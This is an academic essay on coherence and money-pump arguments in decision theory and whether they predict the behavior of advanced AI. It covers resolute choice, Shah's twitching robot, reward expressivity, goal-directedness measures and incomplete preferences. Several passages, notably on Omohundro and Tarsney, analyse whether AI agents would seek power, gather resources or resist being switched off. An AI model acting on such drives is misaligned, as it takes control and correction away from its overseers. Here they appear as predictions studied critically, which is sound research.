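A sophisticated Mr. S. loses a dollar to the upfront pump, but a myopic one loses nothing. The myopic Mr. S. refuses to pay for what he already has, refuses B because he prefers A, and then accepts C. A department head who uses this pump must know both Mr. S.'s preferences and how far ahead he thinks. Repeated offers exploit both versions of Mr. S., provided the sophisticated one would still trust himself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice.

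### The case for sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice on practical grounds in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that resolute agents can safely have a wider range of preferences than sophisticated ones and pay less for their safety. In the upfront pump, for example, a sophisticated Mr. S. pays a dollar, while a resolute one with the same preferences keeps his job without paying. Both prefer A to A⁻, so the resolute agent does better by the sophisticated agent's own standards.

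At the last offer, the resolute Mr. S. holds A, prefers C, and could have C for free. To keep to his plan, he has to choose against his own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. Mr. S. adopted the plan because keeping A was better than ending up with A⁻, but now the alternative to keeping A is C, so the plan no longer gets him what he wants.

Defenders of resolute choice have tried to explain how an agent could keep to its plan without choosing against its preferences. Mr. S. might change his mind when he adopts the plan and come to prefer A to C. Gustafsson answers that if Mr. S. has to give up his circular preferences to escape, the money-pump argument has succeeded. Alternatively, adopting the plan might make Mr. S. unable to accept C. But then he has the option of binding himself at the start, which was not part of the original problem, and we could make that option too expensive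 to use. Finally, Mr. S. might care about sticking to his plans. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about an old plan for its own sake once the reasons for it have gone.

Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent cannot be exploited but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. He also doubts that being open to exploitation is enough to show that circular preferences are irrational.

These replies matter less for predicting what a machine will do. A program that stores a plan and carries it out will keep job A, whether or not its last refusal is irrational. But if the program escapes by changing its preferences, the coherence argument's prediction that they would stop being circular was correct.

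Under a milder kind of resoluteness, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to do something else. This doesn't help Mr. S., because he prefers C to A. It can help an agent that has a preferential gap between the options, because that agent can keep to its plan without ever acting against a preference.

### What the pumps assume

Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole series of possible offers and choices (the decision tree) in advance. Otherwise the agent might lose only because the exploiter knows more, which would not show that it is irrational. Real agents rarely have this knowledge. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers agents that work with only part of the tree and assign subjective values to the rest. Such an agent can maximize expected utility perfectly and still lose money because of a bad estimate, so a loss alone does not show that its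 preferences are incoherent.

He also assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. This assumption, decision-tree separability, rules out sticking to a plan just because the agent made it earlier. A question on an online forum, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, identifies it as critical even for agents with foresight. "Memoryless" is a little too strong, since an agent can remember every offer it has refused and still treat them as irrelevant. But if the agent lets those memories affect its choices, the pumps need not work against it.

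Gustafsson also needs to limit how finely the agent may distinguish outcomes. If Mr. S. could treat "A⁻ when I might have kept A" as worse than ordinary A⁻, he could refuse to pay without going against any of his stated preferences. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them.

In his overall argument, the pump for completeness assumes none of the other three axioms. But the pump for transitivity assumes completeness, the pump for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the argument for continuity assumes the other three. If the pump for completeness fails, most of the case for expected utility fails with it. The pump against circular preferences would survive because it does not assume completeness, but as Thornley pointed out, ruling out circular preferences does not establish transitivity.

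The loss in a money-pump argument may be only a missed gain. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a series of swaps in which an agent with circular preferences misses a free gain. Suppose Mr. S. can swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A plus a dollar. He prefers A to B, B to C, and C even to A plus a dollar. Reasoning backward, he sees that he would refuse the last swap and keep C, so he would also refuse to swap B for C, and so he keeps A at the start. Making all three swaps would have given him A plus a dollar. He has therefore followed a dominated strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, though nobody has taken anything from him.

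Gustafsson does not count missed gains as a sign of irrationality, because an expected utility maximizer can also be forced to miss them. For example, an agent might face an endless series of offers, each of which adds a dollar to what it has. It can stop at any point, but if it never stops, it must give everything back and pay an extra fee. Wherever it stops, it could have had another dollar by accepting one more offer. So if we state the coherence argument in terms of dominated strategies, we have to exclude endless series like this one, or expected utility maximizers will fail the test too.

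### Pumps that leave the agent a choice

A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and non-forcing if the agent may rationally either go along or refuse at some step. The upfront pump is forcing for a sophisticated Mr. S. The original pump is non-forcing for a naive Mr. S., who may plan either to get B and lose a dollar or to keep A. The simplest pump against preferential gaps is also non-forcing, because an agent with no preference between two options may choose either.

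Gustafsson points out that a non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money, since the exploiter may only exchange one item for another. Such a pump is also weaker evidence that an agent will change its preferences, because the agent can avoid it by picking the safe option where it was already free to do so. To avoid a forcing pump, the agent has to change either its preferences or its way of choosing.

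Some philosophers think that even an agent with circular preferences can escape money pumps by changing how it chooses. Arif Ahmed proposed self-regulation, a policy of avoiding, where possible, any option that could rationally lead to a result the agent would not have picked from the full range of available plans. In the upfront pump, a self-regulating Mr. S. refuses to pay the dollar, because he would never have picked A⁻ when he could have had A. Gustafsson replies that this refusal is still irrational, since Mr. S. can predict that he will end up with B. Ahmed answers that Mr. S. has at least avoided exploitation. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to his question of whether circular preferences are rational, but it is highly relevant to predicting how machines will behave.

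But Gustafsson also built a pump that works against self-regulation. In our example, Mr. S. holds a ticket that gives him an equal chance of each of the three jobs. The department head offers to leave him alone for a dollar. If he refuses, the head will offer after the draw to swap A for C, B for A, or C for B, for two dollars. If his preferences are strong enough, Mr. S. would accept any of these swaps, so refusing to pay the dollar would leave him with the same chances of each job, minus two dollars. He therefore pays one dollar to protect himself from his own later choices. Self-regulation doesn't help, because he would have picked neither result, paying one dollar or losing two, from the full range of plans.

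In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They showed that behavior can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They had to add two more conditions to get from maximal opportunism to a consistent ranking of options that also obeys the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of independence.

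This is possible because a preference between two options does not settle what an agent will do in every longer series of choices. Rabinowicz similarly treats preferences as judgments about choices between pairs, which leave open what an agent should choose from a larger set. An agent can therefore have cyclic preferences over pairs without being open to a money pump. Cubitt and Sugden show only what behavior is possible. Anyone using their result as evidence about AI still has to show that a competent system could behave in one of these safe ways.

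### From irrational agents to future machines

Gustafsson assumes that rationality is not a matter of luck, so if certain preferences would force an agent into an irrational choice in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet a money pump, or that circular preferences tend to have bad effects. His argument does not depend on how often such situations arise, but anyone forecasting the behavior of AI needs to know how common they are.

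To use the upfront pump in practice, an exploiter would have to discover a system's circular preferences, know that it reasons backward, control its offers, and convince it that the later offers are real. A commenter in the forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* doubted that pumps were much of a practical worry in AI unless agents had hard-coded intransitive preferences. Omohundro's driver wastes fuel without any exploiter, but he circles the bay only because he is myopic. With a little foresight, he could stop along the way without changing his preferences.

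Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that advanced AI systems may trade far more often than people do, and with parties who have good reason to look for weaknesses. Gustafsson notes that competition between exploiters would reduce each one's profit, but the victims would still lose their money. So cyclic preferences that outsiders can find would be a serious defect in a system that manages money.

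Even so, removing the circular preferences may not be the easiest fix. Developers could restrict whom the system trades with, or make it keep to its plans. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, describes a longstanding objection that an agent can avoid exploitation without correcting the irrationality behind it. He argues that similar objections apply to a newer money pump in which the trades are not spread over time.

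Removing the circle can also require an agent to override strong reasons for a preference. Rabinowicz imagines a hundred options judged by a hundred criteria. Each option beats the one before it on 99 criteria, yet the first beats the last on 99 as well. An agent that follows such large majorities has circular preferences, and to break the circle it must go against 99 of its 100 criteria in at least one comparison.

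A simple repair may stop one pump and make another worse. If Mr. S. never paid for a job that he already had or used to have, he would be safe from all three pumps in the table. But if he applied the same rule to his lottery ticket, he would refuse to pay one dollar to keep it, then pay two dollars after the draw for a job he had never held. Repeated failures of this sort would give him a reason to remove the circle in his preferences, for instance by dropping his preference for C over A. That would not make him an expected utility maximizer, because he might then have a preferential gap between A and C.

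## Whether any behavior can be redescribed as utility maximization

Money-pump arguments work only if we limit how finely an agent may tell outcomes apart. Without such a limit, we can describe Mr. S. as maximizing expected utility even though his preferences are circular, and we can describe a rock the same way. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah based an influential objection to the coherence argument on this fact in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018).

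### A utility function for every policy

Shah starts with an agent's policy, which in this case is a rule that gives an action for every history, meaning every sequence of situations and actions so far. For any policy π, he defines a utility function that awards one point for each step on which the agent does what π prescribes:

U(h, a) = 1 if π prescribes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

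For any policy π, we can define a utility function that gives the agent one point at each step where it does what π prescribes, and zero otherwise. An agent that follows π gets a point at every step, which is the most it could earn, so π maximizes expected utility for that function.

A researcher who had earlier helped publish the construction pointed out that it can fail if the agent can stop running. Suppose the policy is to walk off a cliff at the third step. Following it earns three points, but an agent that turned back at the edge would lose one point and then keep collecting points for as long as it lasted. We can fix this by giving utility 1 to complete histories in which the agent never departs from its policy, and 0 to all others. Shah had assumed that the agent never stops running, and under that assumption both versions work.

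One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to the histories in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to the rest, the robot maximizes expected utility perfectly. So does an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, given a similar utility function. There is no particular way to exploit either, though Shah thinks it hardly makes sense to talk of exploiting the robot, since it doesn't seem to have preferences at all.

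One reader worried that a twitching robot could still be dangerous, because it might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah answered that if we connect a robot's motors to a random number generator, nothing in it is trying to bring about more twitching. As long as nobody disturbs the robot, two different utility functions fit its behavior. One counts twitches, and the other gives 1 for following the policy. If somebody tried to take the battery, a robot that maximized the first function would try to stop them, while one that maximized the second would do whatever its policy prescribes. We can't say what that is unless we already know the policy.

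### Why preferential gaps are still violations

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that no utility function can represent an agent with a preferential gap, while Shah's construction provides a utility function for every agent. Both results are correct because they concern different sets of outcomes.

Suppose the woman who could not decide between jobs in Lisbon and Oslo chooses Oslo over Lisbon with an extra ten euros a year. In another round of offers, she chooses Lisbon without the extra ten euros over Oslo. Between the two Lisbon contracts, she always takes the better-paid one. If the outcomes are the three contracts, no utility function fits these choices, because Oslo would have to be worth at least as much as the better-paid Lisbon contract, which is worth more than the other Lisbon contract, which is worth at least as much as Oslo.

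If the outcomes are histories, the contradiction disappears. "Took Oslo over the better Lisbon contract" and "took the plain Lisbon contract over Oslo" are separate outcomes, and each gets utility 1. This is consistent with the theorem, by which no utility function over the original list of outcomes fits these choices, because the construction uses a different list.

The construction also replaces her preferences with her choices, since the 0-or-1 function records only what she did. If we asked her to compare whole histories, she might well have preferential gaps between some of them, and then the theorem would apply to histories as it did to contracts.

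Shah says the construction is easy because most of the axioms concern lotteries. In a world without chance, an agent's policy leads to a single history, and we can observe only that the agent chose this history over the others. The axioms then require little more than transitivity, which we can satisfy by ranking the chosen history first.

### True but empty

If we allow utility functions over histories, capable agents will certainly act as if they maximize expected utility. But so will incapable agents and broken machines, so the prediction excludes nothing. The coherence argument's third premise, about usefulness, can therefore fail. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales asks whether we can fruitfully model advanced AI with expected utility theory, and we can't if the theory fits every possible behavior.

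A defender of the coherence argument can redescribe any counterexample as a utility maximizer. If an engineer builds a capable agent with incomplete preferences, the defender can say that it maximizes a utility function over histories that rewards it for choosing as it does. The conclusion then still holds, but it no longer supports the predictions that made it interesting. Omohundro expected utility maximizers to gather resources and resist being switched off, and an agent whose utility function merely restates its policy will do these things only if its policy already includes them.

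Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and we mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe, the function is slightly wrong and the result is that he stubs his toe. The fear makes sense for functions that are wrong about a broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. But those functions are a special kind, and coherence does not imply that an AI will have one.

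Shah uses the superintelligent twitching robot to argue that we cannot infer goals from intelligence alone, without claiming that anyone would build one. A system might predict the world very accurately and never use its predictions to choose an action. To conclude that advanced AI will have goals, we need facts about the people or processes that build it. He later wrote that people probably will build goal-directed agents, but that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar arguments don't support this expectation.

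### States or whole histories

One way to restore content to the claim that an agent maximizes utility is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at one moment. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), by Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examines this option. Ngo's traveler, like Omohundro's driver, goes in a circle around San Francisco Bay, and he pays $50 for each of the three legs. He may prefer histories that contain the round trip if the outcomes are complete histories of the universe, but if they are states of the world at one moment, he has spent $150 to get back to where he started.

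Yudkowsky treats such trips as incoherent, so he can't be thinking of outcomes as whole histories. But Ngo points out that no coherence theorem says a utility function has to be about states, and that requiring this would exclude natural goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any one time doesn't contain enough information to tell whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or faked. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Many people's moral views concern how things come about as well as how they end up.

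Even if we require utility to be defined over states, the traveler never returns to exactly the same state, because he is older and remembers the trip. We normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, though the second offer leads to a different state, in which he has an ice cream and remembers refusing one. But no axiom forbids an agent from caring enormously about that memory, or about the exact timing of rustling leaves. If an agent cares about such details, defining utility over states is no more restrictive than defining it over histories.

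Ngo concluded that coherence has content only once we sort outcomes by the features people consider important, and that the standard arguments don't justify this sorting. He preferred Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. In a note he added later, he said he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but he still endorsed his overall argument.

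His second problem is less serious than his first. Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem shows that coherence does rule out some policies if we fix a short list of final states and ignore everything else, but we still have to justify the list.

### Replies to Shah

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Shah had missed how the argument works. He asked readers to imagine training an AI in an environment that scores later outcomes. Strategies that go in circles score worse, so training removes them. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference too. He thinks the same process explains why animals mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want.

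Another commenter answered that this argument has two parts. The first is that the agent will care about outcomes, for some reason that we have to supply. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will choose consistently among them and pursue them in dangerous ways. Shah argues that the second part can't replace the first. Yudkowsky's remarks about training are a good way to supply the missing reason, and they may well be right, but they are a prediction about how developers will train AI, which no coherence theorem implies. Grace also accepts that any behavior fits some utility function, and argues from pressure on agents instead.

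Another critic thought it wildly misleading to say that we can rationalize all behavior as expected utility maximization, because in practice we often know what counts as a resource. A bacterium swimming in search of food has to use limited energy efficiently, so applying a coherence theorem to food and energy yields a claim about the bacterium that could be false. The critic added that the construction over histories works less well when we know what a system would do in situations that never arise. Shah agreed with nearly all of this. He said the extra assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system, and that he was objecting to an abstract argument that assumes only that the agent is intelligent. I think the disagreement should end there, since both sides then accept that the content comes from the choice of resources and outcomes.

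In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez granted that every object perfectly maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behavior and 0 to any others. But he argued that if it is a good idea for you to model something as an expected utility maximizer, its behavior will seem goal-directed, at least to you. Modeling the twitching robot this way is not a good idea, because the utility function is no easier to write down than the twitches.

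### Broome's limit on outcomes

Philosophers faced the same problem before AI researchers did. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man named Maurice who prefers Rome to a mountaineering trip, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying home would be cowardly. His preferences look circular. Maurice can reply that staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, because only the first is cowardly.

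If Maurice may distinguish outcomes however he likes, no one's preferences can ever be shown to violate transitivity. Broome therefore proposed counting outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice's distinction stands if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, and otherwise his preferences are circular. Gustafsson limits how outcomes can be distinguished in money pumps for the same purpose.

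Broome's rule would rule out the twitching robot's utility function, since it is hard to think of a reason to prefer a twitch to the left at noon. But the rule relies on a prior view of which preferences are reasonable. That suits an argument that rational agents ought to satisfy the axioms, but it makes the rule less useful for forecasting, because a trained system might respond to differences that no philosopher would accept as reasons for a preference. James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) suggests asking people how they were distinguishing their options, and calling them inconsistent if they had not been drawing the fine distinctions needed to make their preferences consistent. Under this test, behavior alone can't settle whether someone is consistent.

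More simply, a forecaster can list the outcomes before watching the agent. The list may be crude, but the forecaster can't then expand it to fit whatever the agent does.

### What a reward function cannot express

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the reward for each step depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but never on earlier history. Such a reward is called Markov. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can use a Markov reward to convey any task to a learning agent. They considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

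Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and we can picture it as a robot that visits the hall and then the kitchen every evening. In each room it either turns on the light or leaves it off. Alice wants a light on somewhere and doesn't care where, so three of the four policies are equally acceptable, and only leaving both lights off is bad. Let the rewards be h₁ and h₀ for on and off in the hall, and k₁ and k₀ for on and off in the kitchen. The three good policies must earn the same total:

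h₁ + k₁ = h₁ + k₀ = h₀ + k₁

The first equation gives k₁ = k₀, and comparing the first total with the last gives h₁ = h₀. The bad policy's total, h₀ + k₀, is therefore the same as the other three, so any reward that makes the three good policies equally good makes the bad one just as good.

Alice can succeed if she only requires every acceptable policy to earn more than the unacceptable one. With a reward of 1 for each light turned on, the acceptable policies earn 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one earns 0. But Bob will then always turn on both lights, even though Alice was indifferent among the acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that determine whether any Markov reward fits a given task and construct one if it exists.

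*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses this example and another, in which Alice prefers one policy to a second that differs from it only in a state neither policy ever reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, because they produce the same experience. The paper also notes that a follow-up by Abel and colleagues resolves one of the counterexamples by constructing new states. In our example, we would let the kitchen state include whether the hall light is on, and withhold the reward only if both lights are off. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a reward can express a ranking of policies. Its full title lists three kinds of task that cause trouble: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

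These results don't show how to escape the coherence argument. Alice's task violates none of the four axioms if the outcomes are whole evenings, because a utility of 1 for any evening with a light on represents it perfectly. The results also don't exclude the twitching robot. If a robot's action depends only on its current state, we can assign a reward of 1 to whatever action it takes in each state, which makes its policy optimal. The limits apply to rankings and sets of policies, so we can't detect them by watching an agent follow one policy. To exclude anything from a single policy, we also have to prevent the utility function from depending on the agent's own actions.

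### Inferring preferences from behavior

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. If we don't know how rational it is, we can infer even less from its behavior. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a policy as the result of combining a reward function with a planner that turns rewards into actions. Many such pairs produce the same policy. The agent could be a perfect planner that is rewarded for doing exactly what it does, a planner that perfectly minimizes the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores rewards altogether.

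In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior, researchers can reduce ambiguity by observing the agent in more environments. That does not help here, because each of these planner-reward pairs matches the whole policy. Choosing the simplest pair does not help either, because the degenerate pairs are about as simple as the true one. A description of the true planner and reward already determines the policy, so describing a degenerate pair takes only a short addition, "rewarded for following that policy". Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we need assumptions about the agent's rationality that can't be inferred from its behavior. Anyone who represents an agent as an expected utility maximizer has made such an assumption, which is that the agent makes no mistakes.

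### Measures of goal-directedness

Fernandez's test of whether it is useful to model something as a maximizer becomes more precise if we measure usefulness. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system by its mechanism or by its beliefs and goals, whichever works better. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path directly, whereas if we said the stone "wants" to reach the ground, we'd still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. A mechanical description of the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers, and "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter.

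Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimizes. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_device is the average probability of the observed behavior under different input-output rules, weighted by how plausible each rule was beforehand. M_agent is the corresponding average over possible goals, assuming the agent usually takes a best action for its goal but sometimes makes a mistake.

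"Agents and Devices" applies this method to a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. An agent's goal could be to reach any one of the balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it, which allowed about 10¹⁴ different rules. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps across empty floor, straight toward the red balloon, and each step is the only best move for reaching it. The paper's formulas give these moves a probability of about 0.023 if the triangle is an agent (M_agent) and 0.0035 if it is a device (M_device). If we considered both equally likely beforehand, the triangle is an agent with a probability of roughly 87%. With 400 equally likely balloons and only the red one straight ahead, the same ten steps would give less than 10%, because the prior probability would be divided among so many goals. The answer depends on the observer's assumptions,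 by design. But the method at least penalizes us for inventing goals, whereas Shah's construction lets us invent them without penalty.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given utility function U. They do not assume that it is competent. For a single decision, they consider policies that choose action d in situation s with probability

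π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over all available actions d′. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy gets closer to always choosing the best action. If there are n actions, the goal-directedness of the actual policy π is

MEG = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

This is the average improvement over random guessing, using the best-fitting β. With several decisions, we add up the improvements and account for later choices when modeling each one.

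"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that moves toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, and the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's moves averages −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always ran away would score the same, because the goal of avoiding the cheese predicts its behavior perfectly. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for anything the mouse can't affect.

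If we don't know a system's goal, we can take its maximum goal-directedness score over all utility functions of some chosen variables. If those variables include the system's own actions, Shah's problem returns, because every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They propose leaving the actions out. For example, a robot that always twitches in the same way gets the maximum score if the variables are its own movements, but zero if they are things in the room that it doesn't affect.

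A test of the measure used a small grid with a cliff, a goal square and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent off course. Scores fell as the agent acted at random more often. The score for a known goal also fell as the goal region grew, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But the score for an unknown goal stayed high as the region grew, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

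A low score may mean only that we measured the wrong variables. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different parts of the environment. A utility function that predicts well in familiar conditions may fail in new ones, which is a serious weakness if we want to forecast what a more capable system will do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) avoids some of these problems by giving a model its goal and measuring how fully it uses its abilities to reach it. This method does not show what the model pursues when nobody has given it a goal.

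### What a representation with content would predict

Suppose we fix the outcomes and know that an agent maximizes expected utility over them, but don't know its utility function. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) worked out what we could still predict. He is skeptical that coherence arguments show advanced AI will maximize expected utility, and instead assumes that it will. In his model, an agent faces a decision tree that ends in one of at least three outcomes, and each branch makes certain lotteries over those outcomes available. The agent's utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that favors no outcome over another, rules out no range of utility functions, and almost never gives every outcome the same utility.

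Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely than not to take it, though this isn't certain because it might not care about the extra lotteries. But if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will take it with probability 1, because it can improve on any choice from the smaller set by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It would even accept some small risk to get the larger set. With some idealization, survival and free information are cases of having more options, and money and computing power may be as well.

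The prediction often fails when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as real choices usually do. Suppose there are three outcomes. On one branch, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. On the other, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first branch, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, where its expected utility is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Which branch offers more power therefore depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem.

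He thinks the prediction is strongest for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because no expected utility maximizer could hope for a better position. He expects the result to be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and requires giving up other things the agent values.

All of this depends on defining outcomes without the path that led to them. If outcomes are whole histories, each one includes the agent's first choice, so neither branch can offer every outcome the other does, and Tarsney's guarantee that the agent will seek power no longer holds. He reaches a similar conclusion about agents with preferences about their own actions, because we can't be certain an agent will make any given choice if it might be averse enough to making it. He suspects that such agents would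 still lean toward power on balance, because if we know nothing about their preferences, they are as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, much as he did about shutdown, that an agent may have other values too. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Likewise, how much power an expected utility maximizer would take depends on how heavily it weighs such scruples.

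## Agents that cannot rank every pair of options

Tarsney's predictions concern agents that have a utility function and can therefore rank every pair of lotteries. An agent with a preferential gap can't rank some pairs. If it can still avoid needless losses, it is a counterexample to the coherence argument. Money pumps against completeness are meant to show that it can't avoid such losses.

### The completeness pump

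Suppose the woman choosing between Lisbon and Oslo already holds the better-paid Lisbon contract, which we can call A. The Lisbon contract without the extra ten euros a year is A⁻, and the Oslo job is B. She prefers A to A⁻, but has a preferential gap between B and each of the Lisbon contracts. She knows that she faces at most two choices:

1. She can keep A, which ends the matter, or give it up and move on.
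2. If she moves on, she can take B or A⁻.

She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may move on. She doesn't prefer B to A⁻ either, so she may then take A⁻. She would then have given up ten euros a year for nothing, even though she could foresee the whole sequence. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

The pump is non-forcing, since she could just as well keep A or move on and take B. But if nothing guides her choices between options she cannot rank, she could lose repeatedly. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe an agent that swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade B to B⁺, swaps B⁺ for A, and starts again, losing ten cents each time. They leave the problem for later work, but mention that an agent might avoid this by taking its past decisions into account.

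Gustafsson also has a forcing version, which relies on a principle of precaution. Roughly, an agent should avoid a situation where it might choose something worse if going there can't get it anything better. One reader objected that the agent could just as well go there and not make the bad choice. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge in a footnote to *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic ones.

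### Thornley's rule

Thornley proposes that once an agent has turned down an option, it should never choose anything it likes less than that option. If the woman moves on, she has turned down A, so the rule excludes A⁻ and she takes B. She has no preference between B and A⁻, so the rule doesn't make her act against her preferences. The rule also stops the ten-cent circuit after one payment. Once the agent has B⁺, going back would leave it with A minus ten cents, which it likes less than the A it gave up at the start.

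Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what it will be offered, and can predict its own later choices.

- If it moves on, at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. Otherwise it would have foreseen ending up with something worse and kept X.
- Suppose the rule excludes Y because the agent prefers X to Y. It must then take Z.
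- This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then it would prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and so, by transitivity, X to Z. Both Y and Z would be worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning covers larger decision trees, but only if the agent knows what is coming. If the woman gives up A for B and the Oslo firm then unexpectedly withdraws, she may have to choose between A⁻ and something even worse. The rule excludes both options. Thornley would attribute such a loss to her lack of information, and an agent with complete preferences can lose in the same way.

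The rule lets a refused offer affect a later choice, so it conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption of decision-tree separability. That may count against it as a principle of rationality, but a program can easily keep a list of the offers it has refused. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise treats the completeness pump as depending on how we allow agents to choose.

A critic asked whether an agent that follows the rule has in effect completed its preferences, since after giving up A it reliably takes B over A⁻. An observer could still detect the gap in the woman's preferences with the small-improvement test, which offers her A plus another ten euros in exchange for B. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would always accept, but she may accept or refuse because the rule allows both.

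### Petersen's rule for plans

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this idea into a general theory. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it. It is opportunistic if non-forcing pumps don't work either, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

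His agents' preferences need not be transitive, only Suzumura consistent, which means that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. For these agents he adopts strong maximality, a choice rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first removes every option that is worse than some other option. It then removes any option it considers exactly as good as one already removed, and repeats this step until it can remove no more. Suppose it prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a preferential gap between X and Z. It removes Y because X is better, then removes Z because Z is exactly as good as Y, even though it prefers neither X nor Y to Z. Only X is left. Bradley shows that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent is Suzumura consistent.

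Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. A plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- It is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- No other such plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

At the start of the completeness pump, the plans lead to A, B or A⁻, and the first condition rules out A⁻ because A is better. Once the woman has moved on, B and A⁻ both meet the first condition. Only B was also acceptable at the start, so the second condition rules out A⁻. Since the second condition only narrows the set of plans that are already acceptable, following it never requires the agent to go against a preference.

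Petersen then checks each way of choosing over time:

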